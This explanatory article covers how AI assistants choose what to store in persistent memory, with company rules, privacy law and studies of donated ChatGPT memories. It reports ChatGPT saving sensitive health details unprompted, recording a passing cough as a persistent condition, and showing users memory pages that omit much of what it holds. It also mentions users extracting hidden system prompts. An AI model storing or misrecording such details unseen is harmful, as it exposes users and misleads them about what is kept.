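# How AI assistants learn what to write into their own memory

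## What happens when an assistant writes to its own memory?

An AI assistant with memory keeps notes about its user and consults them in later conversations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have this feature. The notes are mostly short statements in plain language, such as that the user is vegetarian or works night shifts. An assistant's persistent memory is the information it stores outside the current conversation and can use in later ones. Sometimes the user asks the assistant to save something, but more often a language model chooses what to keep. A write decision is a choice to save, change, delete or leave out a piece of information, and a write policy is the rule or learned tendency that governs these choices.

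### Why a model forgets

A language model produces text from the text it receives, and nothing carries over from one conversation to the next by itself. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless by default, so software built on Claude has to send the full conversation history with each request. A newer beta feature keeps the history on Anthropic's side but deletes it within an hour of its last use. Although the chat feels continuous to the user, the model rereads a growing transcript at every turn.

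The transcript has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. Some windows are now very large, so an assistant could in principle reread every past conversation. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), which describes a memory system that later research uses as a baseline, gives two reasons not to rely on this. Months of conversation outgrow any window, and a single remark about diet can be buried in hours of talk about programming. The system also used over 90% fewer tokens, the word fragments that models process, than sending the model everything.

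Notes can lose a lot of information, though. *AdaMem* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on invented ten-week stories. A model given the whole dialogue answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% when it was given Mem0's notes. With a store that held only the facts the test was about, accuracy was 96.2%. That last figure overstates how well note-taking works, because the researchers generated the questions from those same facts. Still, it suggests that a small store can be nearly as useful as a full transcript if it holds the right facts.

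### From a message to a memory

Most systems follow the same four steps. They extract facts from a conversation, store them, retrieve them later and use them to answer. Suppose a user, Maya, writes in March: "I'm training for the Leeds half marathon in May and I don't eat meat. What should I have for dinner before a long run?" The assistant suggests a pasta dish. A model then reads the exchange for anything worth keeping. In Mem0, this extraction step takes in the latest pair of messages, ten earlier ones and a running summary of the conversation, and returns a list of candidate facts. Here it might return that Maya is training for the Leeds half marathon in May and that she doesn't eat meat. The dinner question probably produces no fact to store, since the assistant has already answered it.

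The system stores the two facts in a database, each with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Three weeks later, Maya opens a new chat and asks for a restaurant for Saturday. The system compares her question with the stored embeddings to find the closest memories. It retrieves the fact that she does not eat meat, but not the one about the half marathon, and puts the text into the prompt next to her question. The model then answers much as if she had just mentioned her diet.

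In Chen and colleagues' notation, an extractor E turns a batch of dialogue C into memories, M = E(C), which are added to the store D. To answer a later question q, the system retrieves memories R = Retrieve(D, q) and produces the answer y = A(q, R). The answer can draw on past dialogue only through D, so anything E leaves out cannot help in any later conversation, however good the retrieval is.

New facts may repeat or contradict old ones, so storing takes more than adding lines to a list. For each candidate, Mem0 looks up the ten most similar memories, and a language model chooses one of four operations:

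- **Add** creates a new memory when the store has no equivalent.
- **Update** extends an existing memory with complementary information.
- **Delete** removes a memory that the new information contradicts.
- **Do nothing** (NOOP or NONE in the code) leaves the store as it is.

The memory manager is the model, or the part of a system, that carries out these decisions. *MemFactory* (2026), a framework for training and running agent memory, uses the same four operations.

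Over a few weeks of Maya's chats, the manager would use all of these operations. It adds two notes after her March message, because the store is empty. A week later she asks for a salmon recipe and mentions that fish is fine, so the manager updates the note about her diet to "does not eat meat but eats fish". When she repeats that she wants dinner without meat, it does nothing. In April she writes that her knee has given out, she has dropped the race and she would like gym exercises instead, so the manager deletes the note about the half marathon.

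Managers get such cases wrong. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, describe a user who adopts a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting another, Scout. A manager working from a prompt alone took the second dog for a contradiction, deleted Buddy and added Scout, where an update to "two dogs" was right. (Their remedy is to train the manager by reinforcement learning.)

No stored memory mentions Maya's knee, so it counts as an addition. But the four definitions cover only how a candidate relates to the memories already in the store, not whether Maya wants her assistant to keep a detail about her health. Mem0's extraction step should return only "salient" facts, and its prompt, which *ElasticMem* (2026) reproduces, also allows the store to be left unchanged when a fact is "irrelevant". A good deal of the write policy depends on those two words. Chen and colleagues object that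 most memory systems work on storage and retrieval and leave the write decision under-specified in this way.

### Who starts a write, and when

An assistant makes a requested write when it saves a memory because the user asked, and an unprompted write when it saves one without being asked. Both can use the same mechanism. When ChatGPT gained its memory feature in February 2024, Willison got the model to print its hidden instructions and found a tool named "bio" (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). The model sent the tool a message containing whatever it was to remember, and that text then appeared in the context of future conversations.

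Unprompted writes appear to be far more common than requested ones. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who donated their data, and classed 96% of the memories as unprompted. They counted a write as requested if the user's message contained a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory". Their listed phrases are in English, but 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the method may have missed some requests, though it would have had to miss a great many to overturn this finding. OpenAI's rules limit which sensitive details ChatGPT may save without being asked.

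Writes also differ in timing. The *Background Quickstart Guide* from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, distinguishes writing "in the hot path", where the agent uses a tool to save notes as it talks, from writing in the background, where a separate process extracts memories while the agent carries on. A note saved during the chat is available at once, but the model has to decide what to save while doing its main task. A background process can wait until the conversation ends, so it can include a correction that came ten messages later.

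ChatGPT has moved towards updating its memory in the background. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced what it calls dreaming, a process that curates memories automatically from the user's chat history. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the newer version continually updates a broad summary, whereas the older one keeps an explicit list of items. This makes write decisions harder to check. Users can notice new items on a list and researchers can count them, as Dash and colleagues did, but a continually revised summary has no separate additions to notice or count.

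Assistants that carry out tasks also keep notes about the work. LangChain sorts memories into facts, experiences and rules. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) covers experiences. The agents in that study store records of past tasks and how they did them, then look these up when a new task arrives. A coding agent might also note that a project's tests fail unless a certain database is running. A bad note about the work will usually cause a job to fail rather than embarrass or expose someone, as a bad note about a person can. Some notes are about both the work and a person, such as one recording that Maya wants every code change explained in a single line.

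### Memory, training and chat logs

When Mem0 saves Maya's diet, it adds a line of text to a database, where someone can read, correct or erase it. Unlike training, this leaves the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, unchanged. The survey *Rethinking Memory in LLM based Agents* (2025) separates "parametric" memory in the weights from memory that a system stores outside them. Saved memories can still be used in training. On personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves a separate setting switched on.

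ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chat logs, which are the full transcripts of past conversations. Deleting a chat therefore does not automatically delete the memories that came from it, or vice versa. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a fact to delete both, and to remove it from any files and connected apps. The separation between memories and logs weakens when an assistant can consult old chats in later conversations, because the logs are then persistent memory too. If a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later on again, it may form new memories from the remaining chats.

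### Why saving differs from answering

An assistant has to decide what to save before anyone knows what the information will be used for. When it answers a question, by contrast, it knows what was asked, and the user reads the answer within seconds and can object. The note about Maya's knee could improve an exercise plan in June, or it could turn up in a job application. Chen and colleagues argue that importance is not an intrinsic property of a fact. One user may want an assistant to keep a manager's final decisions, a partner's emotional reactions and a colleague's technical conclusions, but nothing else from those conversations. In training, evidence of whether a save was right therefore comes late, if at all. Yan and colleagues consider it impractical to label every memory operation as correct or incorrect, and judge operations by the answers they later make possible.

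A poor note can also do harm for longer than a poor answer, whose damage is limited to one conversation, because the note can enter the prompt of every later conversation where it looks relevant. Its contents may also end up in web searches, since ChatGPT can use remembered details in its search queries. The user may see little of this. OpenAI warns on its help page that the memory summary can omit details and that the list of sources under a response may not show every factor that shaped it.

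An assistant deciding what to remember can make a wrongful save, storing something the user would not want stored, or a missed save, failing to store something the user would want remembered. Even an accurate note can be a wrongful save if the user would not want it kept. Chhikara and colleagues give an example of a missed save in which a user says she is vegetarian and avoids dairy, then asks for dinner ideas in a new session and the assistant suggests chicken. Users tend to notice missed saves because they have to repeat themselves, but a wrongful save can stay in memory for months before anyone notices.

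Saving everything would eliminate missed saves but cause many wrongful ones, and saving nothing would do the reverse. Even an assistant that saved everything could leave a stored fact out of its answer because, as Chen and colleagues point out, incidental details compete with valued ones at retrieval.

Whether an assistant is wrong to save a fact often depends less on the fact than on where it may go. In the standard theory, set out by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), an information flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a visit to the doctor. A patient will describe her physical condition but not her investments, because the setting has norms about what people reveal. It also has norms about where the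 information goes afterwards, so the doctor may pass her symptoms, but not her name, to a colleague who can help with the diagnosis.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a later restatement of the theory, describes a flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is and on what terms it passes. Maya mentioned her knee to get gym exercises. She is unlikely to mind if the note resurfaces in another exercise plan, because the terms have hardly changed. But if the assistant uses it in a draft letter to an employer, the recipient and the purpose are new. The theory does not count every save as a breach, since Nissenbaum rejects the view that privacy means secrecy or as little data as possible.

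European data protection law instead singles out certain kinds of information. Article 9 of the GDPR, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. *Special Category Data*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the categories as data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, data that reveal their race, ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical convictions or union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person. Information about Maya's knee is health data wherever she mentions it. Her salary is not in any of these categories, although one of Nissenbaum's examples of a privacy norm is that people do not ask their co-workers what they earn.

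## What rules do the makers of assistants set for memory?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's memory rules cover much of Article 9's list. Both companies have told their assistants to leave out health, religion and politics unless the user wants them kept. Google puts fewer limits on what Gemini may store and relies more on letting users see and change it.

Companies explain some of these rules to users in help pages and announcements. They give others to the model in the system prompt, hidden instructions that it receives before the user's first message. OpenAI did not publish its instructions for ChatGPT's "bio" memory tool, but users have got the model to print them. Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt* reproduces one extracted copy, dated 7 August 2025. The copy may contain errors, and ChatGPT has since moved to newer models and a newer memory system, but the copy is far more detailed than OpenAI's help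 page.

The main source for Claude is Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Gemini's rules are in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying questions and answers, updated in October 2026. An older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, adds a limit on what users can ask Gemini to save.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
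|---|---|---|---|
| **What it saves unprompted** | Relevant preferences and details from chats, files and connected apps | Work and projects, people and places in the user's life, communication and technical preferences | Facts, interests and preferences from chats, plus information from connected apps |
| **What it holds back by default** | Health, race, religion, politics, criminal record and precise location, in the 2025 copy from Dejan; the 2026 help page lists no categories | Health, race, ethnicity, religion, politics, gender identity and similar topics | Google states that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats |
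| **What it never saves** | Nothing is off limits if the user asks, in the 2025 copy | Government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history, immigration status | Information that appears to break Google's terms, on the older help page |
| **When it notifies or asks** | A "Memory updated" notice from September 2024; a question if a request is unclear, in the 2025 copy | At the first refusal to save a sensitive topic, at each sensitive save, and when it refuses a request | A pop-up confirms changes that the user makes to the memory summary |
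| **What deletion removes** | The saved memory but not the chat it came from; logs may remain for 30 days | The memory; deleting a chat leaves its memories in place | Deleting a chat stops Gemini from using it to personalise answers |

The companies have similar rules for everyday facts. For the Copilot assistant, Microsoft's *Privacy controls* page lists communication style, favourite topics, goals and recurring tasks.

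### ChatGPT: from a promise to a warning

When OpenAI announced memory in February 2024, it promised to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details" unless the user explicitly asked. The instructions that Dejan reproduces turn this promise into working rules. The model should save a fact if the user asks it to, or if the fact will be useful in later conversations and stay true for a long time. Phrases such as "from now on" are one sign of a lasting fact. The general test is whether knowing the fact would change the model's answers in similar situations.

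Maya's diet easily passes that test, but her plan to eat out on Saturday fails because the model should leave out short-lived facts. The model should also leave out random or redundant facts and anything in a text that the user wants translated or rewritten, presumably because such texts are often about somebody else.

To protect privacy, the model should also avoid "overly-personal details that could feel creepy" and never store anything in a list of sensitive categories unless the user clearly asks. The list closely follows Article 9, including trade union membership, and adds criminal records and precise location. Maya's injured knee is health information, so the model should not save it, though it could probably note that she now prefers exercising at the gym.

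The ban on sensitive categories applies only to information that "directly" asserts a personal attribute. ChatGPT may not record that a user is LGBTQ+, but it may record that the user "frequently engages with LGBTQ+ advocacy content". It may not write "User is Latino", but it may write that someone is an international student from Taiwan. The ban is looser than Article 9, which also covers data that reveal a person's ethnicity or politics without stating them. Someone who read the note about advocacy content could still guess, rightly or wrongly, at the user's identity.

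An explicit request overrides all these limits, even if the fact is trivial. The model must ask if it cannot tell whether the user is making a request, but the instructions require no other questions. If Maya mentions her knee in passing, the model should not save the fact and need not ask whether she wants it to.

*ChatGPT 5 System Prompt B*, a second copy posted online by Zei33 (2026), is dated 27 September 2025. It is shorter but has the same line about creepy details and nearly the same categories. It lacks the permission to store indirect hints, which could mean that OpenAI changed the rule or that the copy is incomplete. The overlap between the two copies makes it more likely that the main rules are genuine.

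These instructions were for a model writing one note at a time, whereas the newer "dreaming" process revises a summary in the background. OpenAI now warns on its October 2026 help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. It advises people to review their settings, or to use a non-personalised temporary chat for conversations they don't want remembered.

This is a weaker assurance than the one from 2024, and it leaves more of the work to the user. The earlier rule may still apply, because a company can tell a model to avoid health details and still expect some to get through. But OpenAI does not say on the page whether the limits on individual notes also apply to the summary, or which topics the background process should leave out.

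OpenAI has also changed how it notifies users about memories. In September 2024, after feedback from early users, it made ChatGPT announce memory updates, with a link to review and delete saved memories. The 2026 help page doesn't mention a notice at each save. Users may instead see a list of sources under an answer that draws on personal context, so they may discover a memory when ChatGPT uses it, perhaps months after the conversation in which they might have objected to it.

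Some controls do less than their names suggest. Selecting "Don't mention this again" beside an item in the summary makes ChatGPT refer to it less but does not delete the source. If users turn off the setting for referring to chat history, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

### Claude: a switch for sensitive topics

Anthropic revised Claude's memory in August 2026. Claude now saves short files, sorted by topic, during the conversation, whereas the older version summarised conversations afterwards. The older version, which some Enterprise customers still have, concentrated on work, but Claude now also remembers people and places in the user's life. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that saving during the conversation deprives users of a pause at the end when they might decide it was not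 worth keeping.

By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics to memory. If Maya mentions her knee, Claude leaves it out. The first time Claude leaves out a sensitive topic, it shows her a notice that lets her turn on a setting called "Include sensitive topics in memory". If she turns it on, Claude saves such topics from then on but does not go back for earlier remarks, so she may have to mention her knee again.

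Each later save on a sensitive topic comes with its own notice above the message box. Anthropic requires this notice for saving, so Claude does not store the information on an older version of the mobile app that cannot display it. If Maya declines a notice or later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has already saved.

Anthropic keeps some information out of Claude's memory even if the user asks Claude to remember it. The help page lists government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, omits financial account numbers from the list and adds anything that violates the company's Acceptable Use Policy. Anthropic presents both lists as examples, so they may differ only in wording. ChatGPT's extracted instructions contain no such exclusions,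 so under those rules a user could have ChatGPT remember a criminal conviction by asking it to.

Claude used to remove deleted chats from its memory summary within 24 hours. It now keeps memories from a deleted chat until the user deletes them separately, as ChatGPT does with saved memories. Users can read Claude's memories topic by topic.

On workplace accounts, the organisation has to turn on memory and sensitive topics separately, and Claude saves nothing sensitive until the employee also opts in. Account owners cannot view or edit an employee's individual memories, but administrators can export memory data along with conversations. An employee who lets Claude remember a health condition may therefore be giving the employer access to that information.

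Both companies are more cautious with regulated medical data. Anthropic does not offer memory to organisations with agreements under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. OpenAI turns its newer memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and tells customers who turn it on not to enter protected health information while using it.

### Gemini and Muse: visible summaries and profiles of friends

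Google states that when Gemini's memory is on, the assistant may use sensitive information from the user's chats to personalise its answers. Like OpenAI, Google recommends a temporary chat for anything the user does not want remembered. Under EU and UK law, Google gives the user's consent as its legal basis for the memory feature, and users can withdraw that consent. In Canada, however, the setting that lets Gemini learn from past chats is on by default, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*.

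The main safeguard is a memory summary that users can inspect. In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, Keverenge (2026) describes Gemini's version as a page that sorts personal details under headings such as background, relationships and work, with a history of changes. Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge could open it with a free account elsewhere. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) reports that the summary can contain health details and information from connected apps.

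Ellis also told Gemini to delete the fact that she had two cats. Afterwards it could no longer give the number, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats. One test on one account proves little about deletion in general, but it shows how a record of a deletion can reveal part of what the user deleted, which would matter more if the subject were an illness.

When a user deletes something from another app, such as an email, Gemini's answers may not reflect the deletion until days later. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes it.

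Meta built Muse, the assistant it launched in September 2026, to carry out errands as well as answer questions. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta advertises that the assistant can act on details a person mentioned only once. In one example, Muse remembers the dietary restrictions of the user's friends before it sends invitations to a dinner party. Such a restriction may point to an allergy or a religion, and Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of something Claude leaves out unless the user opts in. The friends may also never have used Muse or agreed to anything.

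Booth (2026) reviewed Muse's internal instructions for TIME and reported in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* that Muse maps users and their contacts, including people who do not use it, and shares anonymised insights across its system. According to a WIRED account relayed in Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), the instructions call for hourly updates to contacts' profiles, covering relationships, personal history and ways to strengthen connections.

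ChatGPT's older rules are also weak on information about other people. In the fuller of the two extracted copies, the sensitive categories cover "the user's personal attributes". Read literally, they would stop ChatGPT from saving that Maya has depression but not that her sister does, unless it classified the note as one that could feel creepy.

### Categories, settings or judgment

A fixed list of categories lets users know in advance what an assistant will leave out, and lets outsiders test whether it does. Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window* describes this approach in the Firefox browser's assistant, where filters help prevent memories about health, finance and legal matters. Refusing to remember something even on request makes most sense for information like a government ID number, which could do serious damage in the wrong hands and rarely improves an answer. There is less reason to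 refuse for immigration status. Someone who uses Claude for months to prepare a visa application has a good reason to want their status remembered, and has to explain it again in each new chat.

Lists also miss many private matters. A quarrel with Maya's sister or an affair, like her salary, would fall outside most of the named categories, though many people would mind an assistant saving these more than they would mind it saving a note about a sore knee.

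The argument for a user setting is that people disagree about what is sensitive. Anthropic's example is the gluten allergy, which one person may want to keep private and another may be tired of repeating whenever they plan meals. A setting lets each of them choose, but Claude has only one switch for all sensitive topics. If Maya wants Claude to remember her knee, she must also let it save her politics and religion, or delete those notes as they appear.

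The notices make that possible, but David Gewirtz, a reviewer at ZDNET, doubted that a person who is struggling and wants help would be reassured by a warning every time the subject came up, according to The Next Web. Less frequent notices would be gentler, but the assistant would save more without the user seeing it.

General guidance such as "avoid creepy details" can cover the affair and the quarrel, which no list names. It also allows for context, since a child's name may be welcome in a note about birthday plans but unsettling in one about a custody dispute. However, neither extracted copy of ChatGPT's instructions defines "creepy", so the model has to predict how a user would feel about a note that may resurface months later. Users cannot tell beforehand which details it will judge creepy, and a new model may judge differently. OpenAI is therefore sensible to combine this guidance with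 a list of categories. The list sets a minimum, and the model uses its judgment for whatever the list omits.

Mistral, a French AI company, explains in *What is the Memories feature?* that its assistant may save what users explicitly state but not what it infers from their prompts. Inferences can be wrong. For example, in Google's *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) describes how Gemini might conclude from a receipt that a user enjoys heavy metal, when the concert tickets were a present for a brother. Mistral's rule would prevent that kind of mistake, but it doesn't protect a secret that the user states outright.

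Google has also set a limit on how Gemini uses sensitive information, as distinct from what it stores. According to Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google aims to keep Gemini from making proactive assumptions about data such as the user's health, though Gemini will discuss the data if asked. This is closer to contextual integrity than a list of forbidden topics, because Gemini can use a note about Maya's knee for an exercise plan without being invited to bring it up elsewhere. It is also harder to get right, because the assistant must judge correctly every time the note might seem relevant, instead of deciding once not to save it.

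## What do assistants store, and what do users want forgotten?

Researchers who studied copies of people's chat histories found that ChatGPT had saved many sensitive details, despite OpenAI's 2024 promise to steer it away from saving them unprompted. Most of the notes in these histories are harmless, though, and people don't always mind the sensitive ones. When researchers asked people what they would like an assistant to forget, the answers included shame, loneliness and secret job searches, none of which are on the companies' lists.

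### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

Dash and colleagues recruited their 80 participants through Prolific, a platform where people take part in research for pay. Each had actively used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations with it, so the sample leaves out occasional users. The participants requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR's right of access and gave it to the researchers. Fifteen participants had no ChatGPT memories in their data.

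In these files, a record from the "bio" tool marks each change to memory. The researchers used the links in each record to find the text ChatGPT had sent to the tool and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 notes in 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, or about one note for every eleven messages. The method picks up notes that users later removed from memory, but it probably misses notes from chats that users deleted before requesting their data. If people tend to delete their most private chats, the results understate how much sensitive information ChatGPT saved.

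Only 84 of the notes (4%) followed a detectable request, and 40 of the 65 people with memories never made one. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each note using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% of the notes as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data. But 54% of the people with memories had at least one special-category note, and 35% had one about their health. One note in Italian recorded that the user had rheumatoid arthritis.

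These labels are rough. On a sample of 100 English notes, two of the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time, but GPT-4o agreed with them only 74% of the time on average. The researchers do not report agreement separately for special-category data, and with an error rate that high, the true share could be well above or below 7%. The 28% figure for personal data is probably too low under the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person. Nearly every note in somebody's account would arguably qualify, but GPT-4o seems to have looked for notes with identifying details, such as names and jobs.

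Even so, the notes are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise. About 140 of the 2,050 notes (7 per cent) were sensitive, but people made only 84 detectable requests on any subject. Even if all 84 had concerned something sensitive, ChatGPT would still have saved about 60 sensitive notes unprompted.

The researchers also report that 52% of the notes contain psychological information. They had GPT-4o look for seven kinds of mental state, including beliefs, emotions and desires, taken from research on how people understand each other's minds. GPT-4o was much more reliable at this task, matching the researchers' own labels 93% of the time. One note recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions, and another recorded that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

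Most of the notes are less intimate than the 52% figure suggests. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological notes recorded a desire, but the researchers count preferences and goals as desires, so a wish for shorter answers could qualify. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological notes, or about 7% of all notes. ChatGPT seems to have recorded lasting goals more often than passing moods, as its instructions required.

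### Were the notes accurate?

Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. They base this on the finding that, on average, 84% of the words in a note also appeared somewhere in the user's history, compared with 47% in the message that prompted the note. But almost any word will turn up in a long enough history. The researchers also counted ChatGPT's earlier notes as part of the history, so a mistaken note could support a later one that repeated it.

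In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o read each note alongside the user's history and rated how well the history supported it. It rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings are undeserved, because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. Others are for notes that went beyond what the user had said. For example, one person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend.

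So ChatGPT mostly wrote down what people had told it, which says little about whether they wanted it written down.

As a remedy, the researchers built Attribution Shield, a tool that screens messages before ChatGPT sees them. It warns users when a message could produce a sensitive memory and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on 36 messages, two of the researchers judged that at least 87% of the reworded questions still drew a useful answer. The drawback is that users have to withhold facts about themselves, such as their health or history, even when those facts would improve the answer.

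### A larger collection from other countries

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analysed 12,112 memories from 766 of the more than 1,200 people who donated their ChatGPT histories. The donors came from countries including India, Brazil and Pakistan. GPT-5 labelled each memory on nine points, such as whether it contained health information, passwords or details about other people. It then judged what each person's memories revealed as a set.

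Garimella calls the work a first pass. It took him a few hours with AI coding tools and cost less than ten dollars. He spot-checked some results but does not report how often GPT-5's labels agreed with a person's. His sample is much larger than that of Dash and colleagues, but his individual labels were checked less.

| | Dash and colleagues | Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| **People with memories** | 65 | 766 |
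| **Notes** | 2,050 | 12,112 |
| **Main locations** | United States and western Europe | India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere |
| **Labels** | GPT-4o, compared with human labels on 100 notes | GPT-5, with spot checks |
| **Unprompted notes** | 96% | 99.4% |
| **Notes with names** | About 11% | 14.6% |
| **Sensitive notes** | 7% with special-category data | 0.7% "highly sensitive" |

In both analyses, ChatGPT wrote nearly all the notes unprompted, a minority of the notes were sensitive, and names appeared at similar rates. The figures for sensitive notes differ mainly because they measure different things. Garimella's narrow group includes mental-health crises, addiction, domestic violence and immigration status, among other topics, whereas special-category data would include any mention of an illness or a religion.

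About 65% of Garimella's notes held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. A typical one records that the user is building an app with a particular programming tool. At the other extreme, ChatGPT had saved a working username and password from a student's database homework, and a list of psychiatric drugs with their doses. Another note recorded missed mortgage payments and the threat of losing a home.

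Over a quarter of the users had notes that identified somebody else, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. Garimella had not expected to find so much about other people. ChatGPT's 2025 rules did little to protect them.

Notes that are harmless individually can also identify a user when combined. Garimella gives the example of three notes recording that a user comes from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP and has a pregnant wife called Maria. Together, these might be enough to find him. GPT-5 rated 83% of the users with three or more notes at medium risk of identification, and 13 people at high risk. A memory manager that judges each new fact separately would miss this risk.

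Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, appear to have studied the same donors, since they also found 766 people with memories in a similar collection. Their results therefore aren't independent confirmation, but they help with the problem of detecting requests. Dash and colleagues had searched only in English, while Zaman and Hoque also searched in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for typing errors. They still classed 95.4% of memory updates as unprompted. The share of requests was about eight times higher than in Garimella's analysis, so it depends heavily on the method, but requests were rare in both analyses.

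Zaman and Hoque also report that 41% of the memory entries contained health disclosures, far more than the other two analyses suggest. Most of these entries were in a category for age, gender or occupation, details that count as health information only when they give context to a medical question. Without that category, the share falls to about 16%, and some of what remains is diet and exercise. Their examples are more useful, and show ChatGPT turning a passing complaint into a standing fact. For instance, when a person mentioned a cough and a mild fever, ChatGPT recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough".

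### What newer assistants keep

All of these histories date from before OpenAI's newer memory system became the default. Zaman and Hoque's donors supplied their data in February 2026. By September, as far as the two researchers could tell, the files users can download from OpenAI no longer contained memory entries. Researchers may therefore have to study the current system without those entries.

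In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested what assistants store, using free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two users and gave each one 83 personal attributes, from a home address to a history of drug use, with unusual values that a model could not easily guess. The invented users revealed these details while asking for help with everyday tasks and never asked an assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the memories. To see what was left, they looked at the memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered and finally asked about each attribute by name.

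ChatGPT had kept 81% of the attributes, including 91% of those about health. Copilot had kept 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%. Claude kept the least overall but stored every financial attribute. (The test took place before Anthropic revised Claude's memory in August.)

ChatGPT's memory page listed 40% of the attributes, about half of what the researchers could get out of ChatGPT itself, and the memory pages for Gemini and Copilot listed none. A user who checked these pages for unwanted notes would have missed many of them.

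Some of this hidden memory may just have been old chat data. ChatGPT still answered 27% of the direct questions correctly 48 hours after the researchers had deleted everything, and OpenAI allows up to 30 days for some deletions. The invented users also revealed far more about themselves in a few weeks than most people would, so the results show how much the assistants keep when someone tells them a lot, not how much they hold about a typical user. Still, the results contain no evidence that the newer ChatGPT had become more careful about health.

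### What people want an assistant to forget

None of these studies asked anyone whether a note was welcome. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States to recall something they had told an AI assistant and later wished it would forget. For each incident, participants described the situation, the kind of information, when they began to want it forgotten and what worried them. The researchers told them not to repeat the sensitive message.

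After removing eight empty answers, Xu and colleagues had 179 incidents from 146 people. Three researchers read the same 30 incidents separately and combined their notes into 14 categories. Two of them then applied the categories to the rest and added a fifteenth for stigmatised or taboo activities. No new category emerged after the first 143 incidents, so the team recruited 50 more people to test the list, and all the incidents those people reported fitted it. When the two researchers coded the incidents independently with the final list, they agreed strongly (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

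The table gives the 15 categories and compares them with Article 9 of the GDPR.

| Category | Examples | In Article 9? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identifying information | Names, addresses, account details | No |
| Health | Symptoms, diagnoses, therapy | Yes |
| Finances | Income, debt, hardship | No |
| Legal and administrative proceedings | Lawsuits, immigration, custody | No |
| Professional identity and career | Job searches, poor performance, conflict at work | No |
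| Intimate body and sexual information | Sexual activity, pregnancy, fertility | Yes |
| Romantic relationships | Dating, cheating, break-ups | Only if it concerns sex life or orientation |
| Family and close relations | Children, relatives, close friends | No |
| Risky interpersonal relationships | Conflicts with friends, colleagues or neighbours | No |
| Emotional vulnerability | Loneliness, shame, despair | Only if it amounts to health data |
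| Negative self-image | Feeling unattractive or incompetent | Only if it amounts to health data |
| Adverse events and trauma | Abuse, bereavement, eviction | Only if it amounts to health data |
| Stigmatised or taboo activities | Drug use, adult-content work, rule-breaking | Only if it concerns health or sex life |
| Cultural and ethnic background | Race, ancestry, heritage | Yes |
| Ideological beliefs | Religion, politics, activism | Yes |

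Article 9 clearly covers only four of the categories. California's privacy law adds financial information and account credentials, among other things, but it doesn't mention how people feel about themselves either.

Xu and colleagues point out that someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed. An employer who learned of the search could hold it against them. Yet the fact passes the usual tests of usefulness, since it stays true for months and would help the assistant with applications. A memory manager following OpenAI's 2025 instructions would have good reason to save it. One of the notes that Dash and colleagues collected records that a user was preparing for a job interview.

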